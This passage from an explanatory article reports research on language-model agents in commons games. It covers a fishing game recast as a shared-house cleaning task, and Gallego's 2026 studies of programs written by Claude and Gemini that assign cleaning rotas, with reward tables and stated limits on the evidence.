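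Curvo and colleagues also rewrote the fishing game as a shared house where agents must remove rubbish, without changing the mathematics. Most of the models that had emptied the lake kept the house habitable for the full year, and some agents proposed a cleaning rota, which none had done when fishing. Models may therefore be more likely to share out a chore than to limit their own harvest, even when the two games have the same structure.

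No other group appears to have published a replication of *OpenSocialJax* by early December 2026. Both mixed-team results come from the same three seeds, so few cases support the contrast between the games, although the games' rules give a good reason to expect it.

### Programs that assign the cleaning

Language models can also write a program that controls the agents instead of choosing every move themselves. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one program for all ten agents in a version of Clean Up where agents lose a point for every cleaning shot. Each model then revised its program three times. After each attempt, the model received the average reward and, in some runs, also measures such as how equal the rewards were and how late in the game agents were still eating.

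With the extra measures, Gemini's teams earned 2.75 points per step instead of 1.79, and Claude's earned 1.37 instead of 1.14. Gallego's explanation is that a low average reward can result from too few cleaners or too many, and the reward alone doesn't show which. In one program written from rewards alone, only four of the ten agents could ever clean. With fuller feedback, the model wrote a program that sent more agents to the river as pollution rose. The agents in OpenSocialJax had even less information, since each knew only its own score.

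In a follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), a coding agent redesigned the prompts, feedback and tools that the program-writing model received. When its goal was the highest total reward, it had some agents clean permanently. When its goal was to help the worst-off agent, it usually introduced a rota. These are the averages for programs that Gemini wrote:

| Goal | Points per step for the whole team | Points for the worst-off agent over 1,000 steps |
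|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 3.20 | −211 |
| Best result for the worst-off agent | 3.16 | 290 |

Sharing the cleaning fairly reduced Gemini's total by only about 1%, so taking turns can be nearly as efficient as having permanent cleaners, even though agents lose time walking between the river and the orchard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had more difficulty programming a rota, and its total fell from 3.12 to 2.57.

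These programs do not show that self-interested agents would keep to a rota. As Gallego points out, one program runs every agent, so no agent can decide to skip its turn. An agent in OpenSocialJax can decide to skip its turn, and it has no way to propose a rota to its teammates.
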